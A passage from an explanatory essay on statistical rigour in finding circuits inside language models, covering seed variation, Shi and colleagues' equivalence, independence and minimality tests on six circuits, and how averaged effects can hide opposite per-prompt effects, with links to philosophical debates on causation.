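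Some search methods are also random. Vaidyanathan and colleagues retrained theirs with 5 to 35 random seeds for each model and task, and reported 95% intervals. They added seeds where the first five had not clearly separated their method from exact patching of single heads, and they warn that a clear difference in those cases is weaker evidence. Adding runs when a result is unclear gives more chances to find a difference by luck. The intervals describe only variation between seeds, so they can be narrow even if a different set of prompts would give a different circuit.

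### Testing whole circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies statistical tests to six whole circuits that other researchers also use to judge methods for finding circuits. Two come from small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four by hand. Two of these are in GPT-2 small, one for completing names and one for predicting later years. The other two are in smaller models, one for completing Python documentation and one for induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

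Three strict tests ask whether a circuit is ideal.

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other, with a probability within 0.1 of one half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge would.

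| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Induction | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Python documentation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Name completion | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Later years | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues measure a cut-off instead of assuming one. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 times for the smaller models and 10,000 times for GPT-2. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if there is significant evidence that its effect does not exceed 90% of these random effects. They apply the Bonferroni correction because one circuit can contain many edges.

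Unlike a fixed τ, this cut-off adjusts to the model and the task. But it shows only that an edge has a larger effect than a random one, and that effect can still be very small. The circuit for Python documentation passes, yet Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its edges without making it less faithful. The random edges had effects close to zero, so even an edge with a tiny effect could exceed them.

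Passing the other two tests is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because both assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it. A circuit can therefore pass because the sample was too small to reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens. Failing a test is more informative. In the name-completion task, for example, the circuit fails because the scores of the network without it are still related to the full model's, which means the circuit leaves out something relevant to the task.

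Shi and colleagues also compared each hand-made circuit with 100 random circuits. The two from GPT-2 were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the two from smaller models beat random circuits containing 30%. This is strong evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary selections, but it doesn't show that every edge in them matters, since about half the edges in the circuit for later years, and about 20% in the one for name completion, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

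In both GPT-2 circuits, replacing activations throughout the whole model with those from altered prompts did less damage than replacing them only in the circuit. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, and they report that circuits in general are not robust to changes in the experimental setup.

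### One average, two opposite effects

An average effect can be precise and still not match the effect on any single prompt. The head with an average rise of 0.12 might raise the probability of the correct verb by 0.30 on 59 of the 84 prompts and lower it by 0.30 on the other 25. The average and standard error would be the same. Adding prompts of the same kinds would make the average more precise but would not reveal the split.

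Methods differ in whether such effects cancel. Marks and colleagues average the signed effects before applying their threshold, so this head would score 0.12. The pruning method in the ACDC paper and the minimality test of Shi and colleagues take the absolute value of the effect on each prompt before averaging. This gives 0.30 but no longer shows that the head sometimes works against the correct verb.

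Philosophers have considered the same problem for general causal claims. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, where a context specifies which of the effect's other causes are present. Ellery Eells defended a similar requirement, known as contextual unanimity. By this standard, the head does not cause correct verbs in general, because it makes them less likely in some contexts. John Dupré objected that the requirement is too strict, because we would still say that smoking causes lung cancer even if a rare gene made smoking protect its carriers from the disease.

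Strict unanimity would rule out most components of a language model, since a large enough collection of text will usually contain some prompt on which a component has the opposite effect. A claim about one run doesn't require unanimity, because the prompt fixes the context and p1 − p0 has a definite sign. Looking for contexts where the effect reverses is still useful, because they can show that the researcher has described the behaviour wrongly.

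Suppose the 59 prompts resemble "The manager", and the 25 resemble "The manager near the cars", where a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. If the head promotes the verb form that matches the nearest noun, it will promote "is" in the first kind and "are" in the second. With only these two verbs available, it raises the probability of the form that matches the nearest noun by 0.30 on all 84 prompts. The head then meets Cartwright's condition on this sample as a cause of agreement with the nearest noun, not of agreement with the subject.
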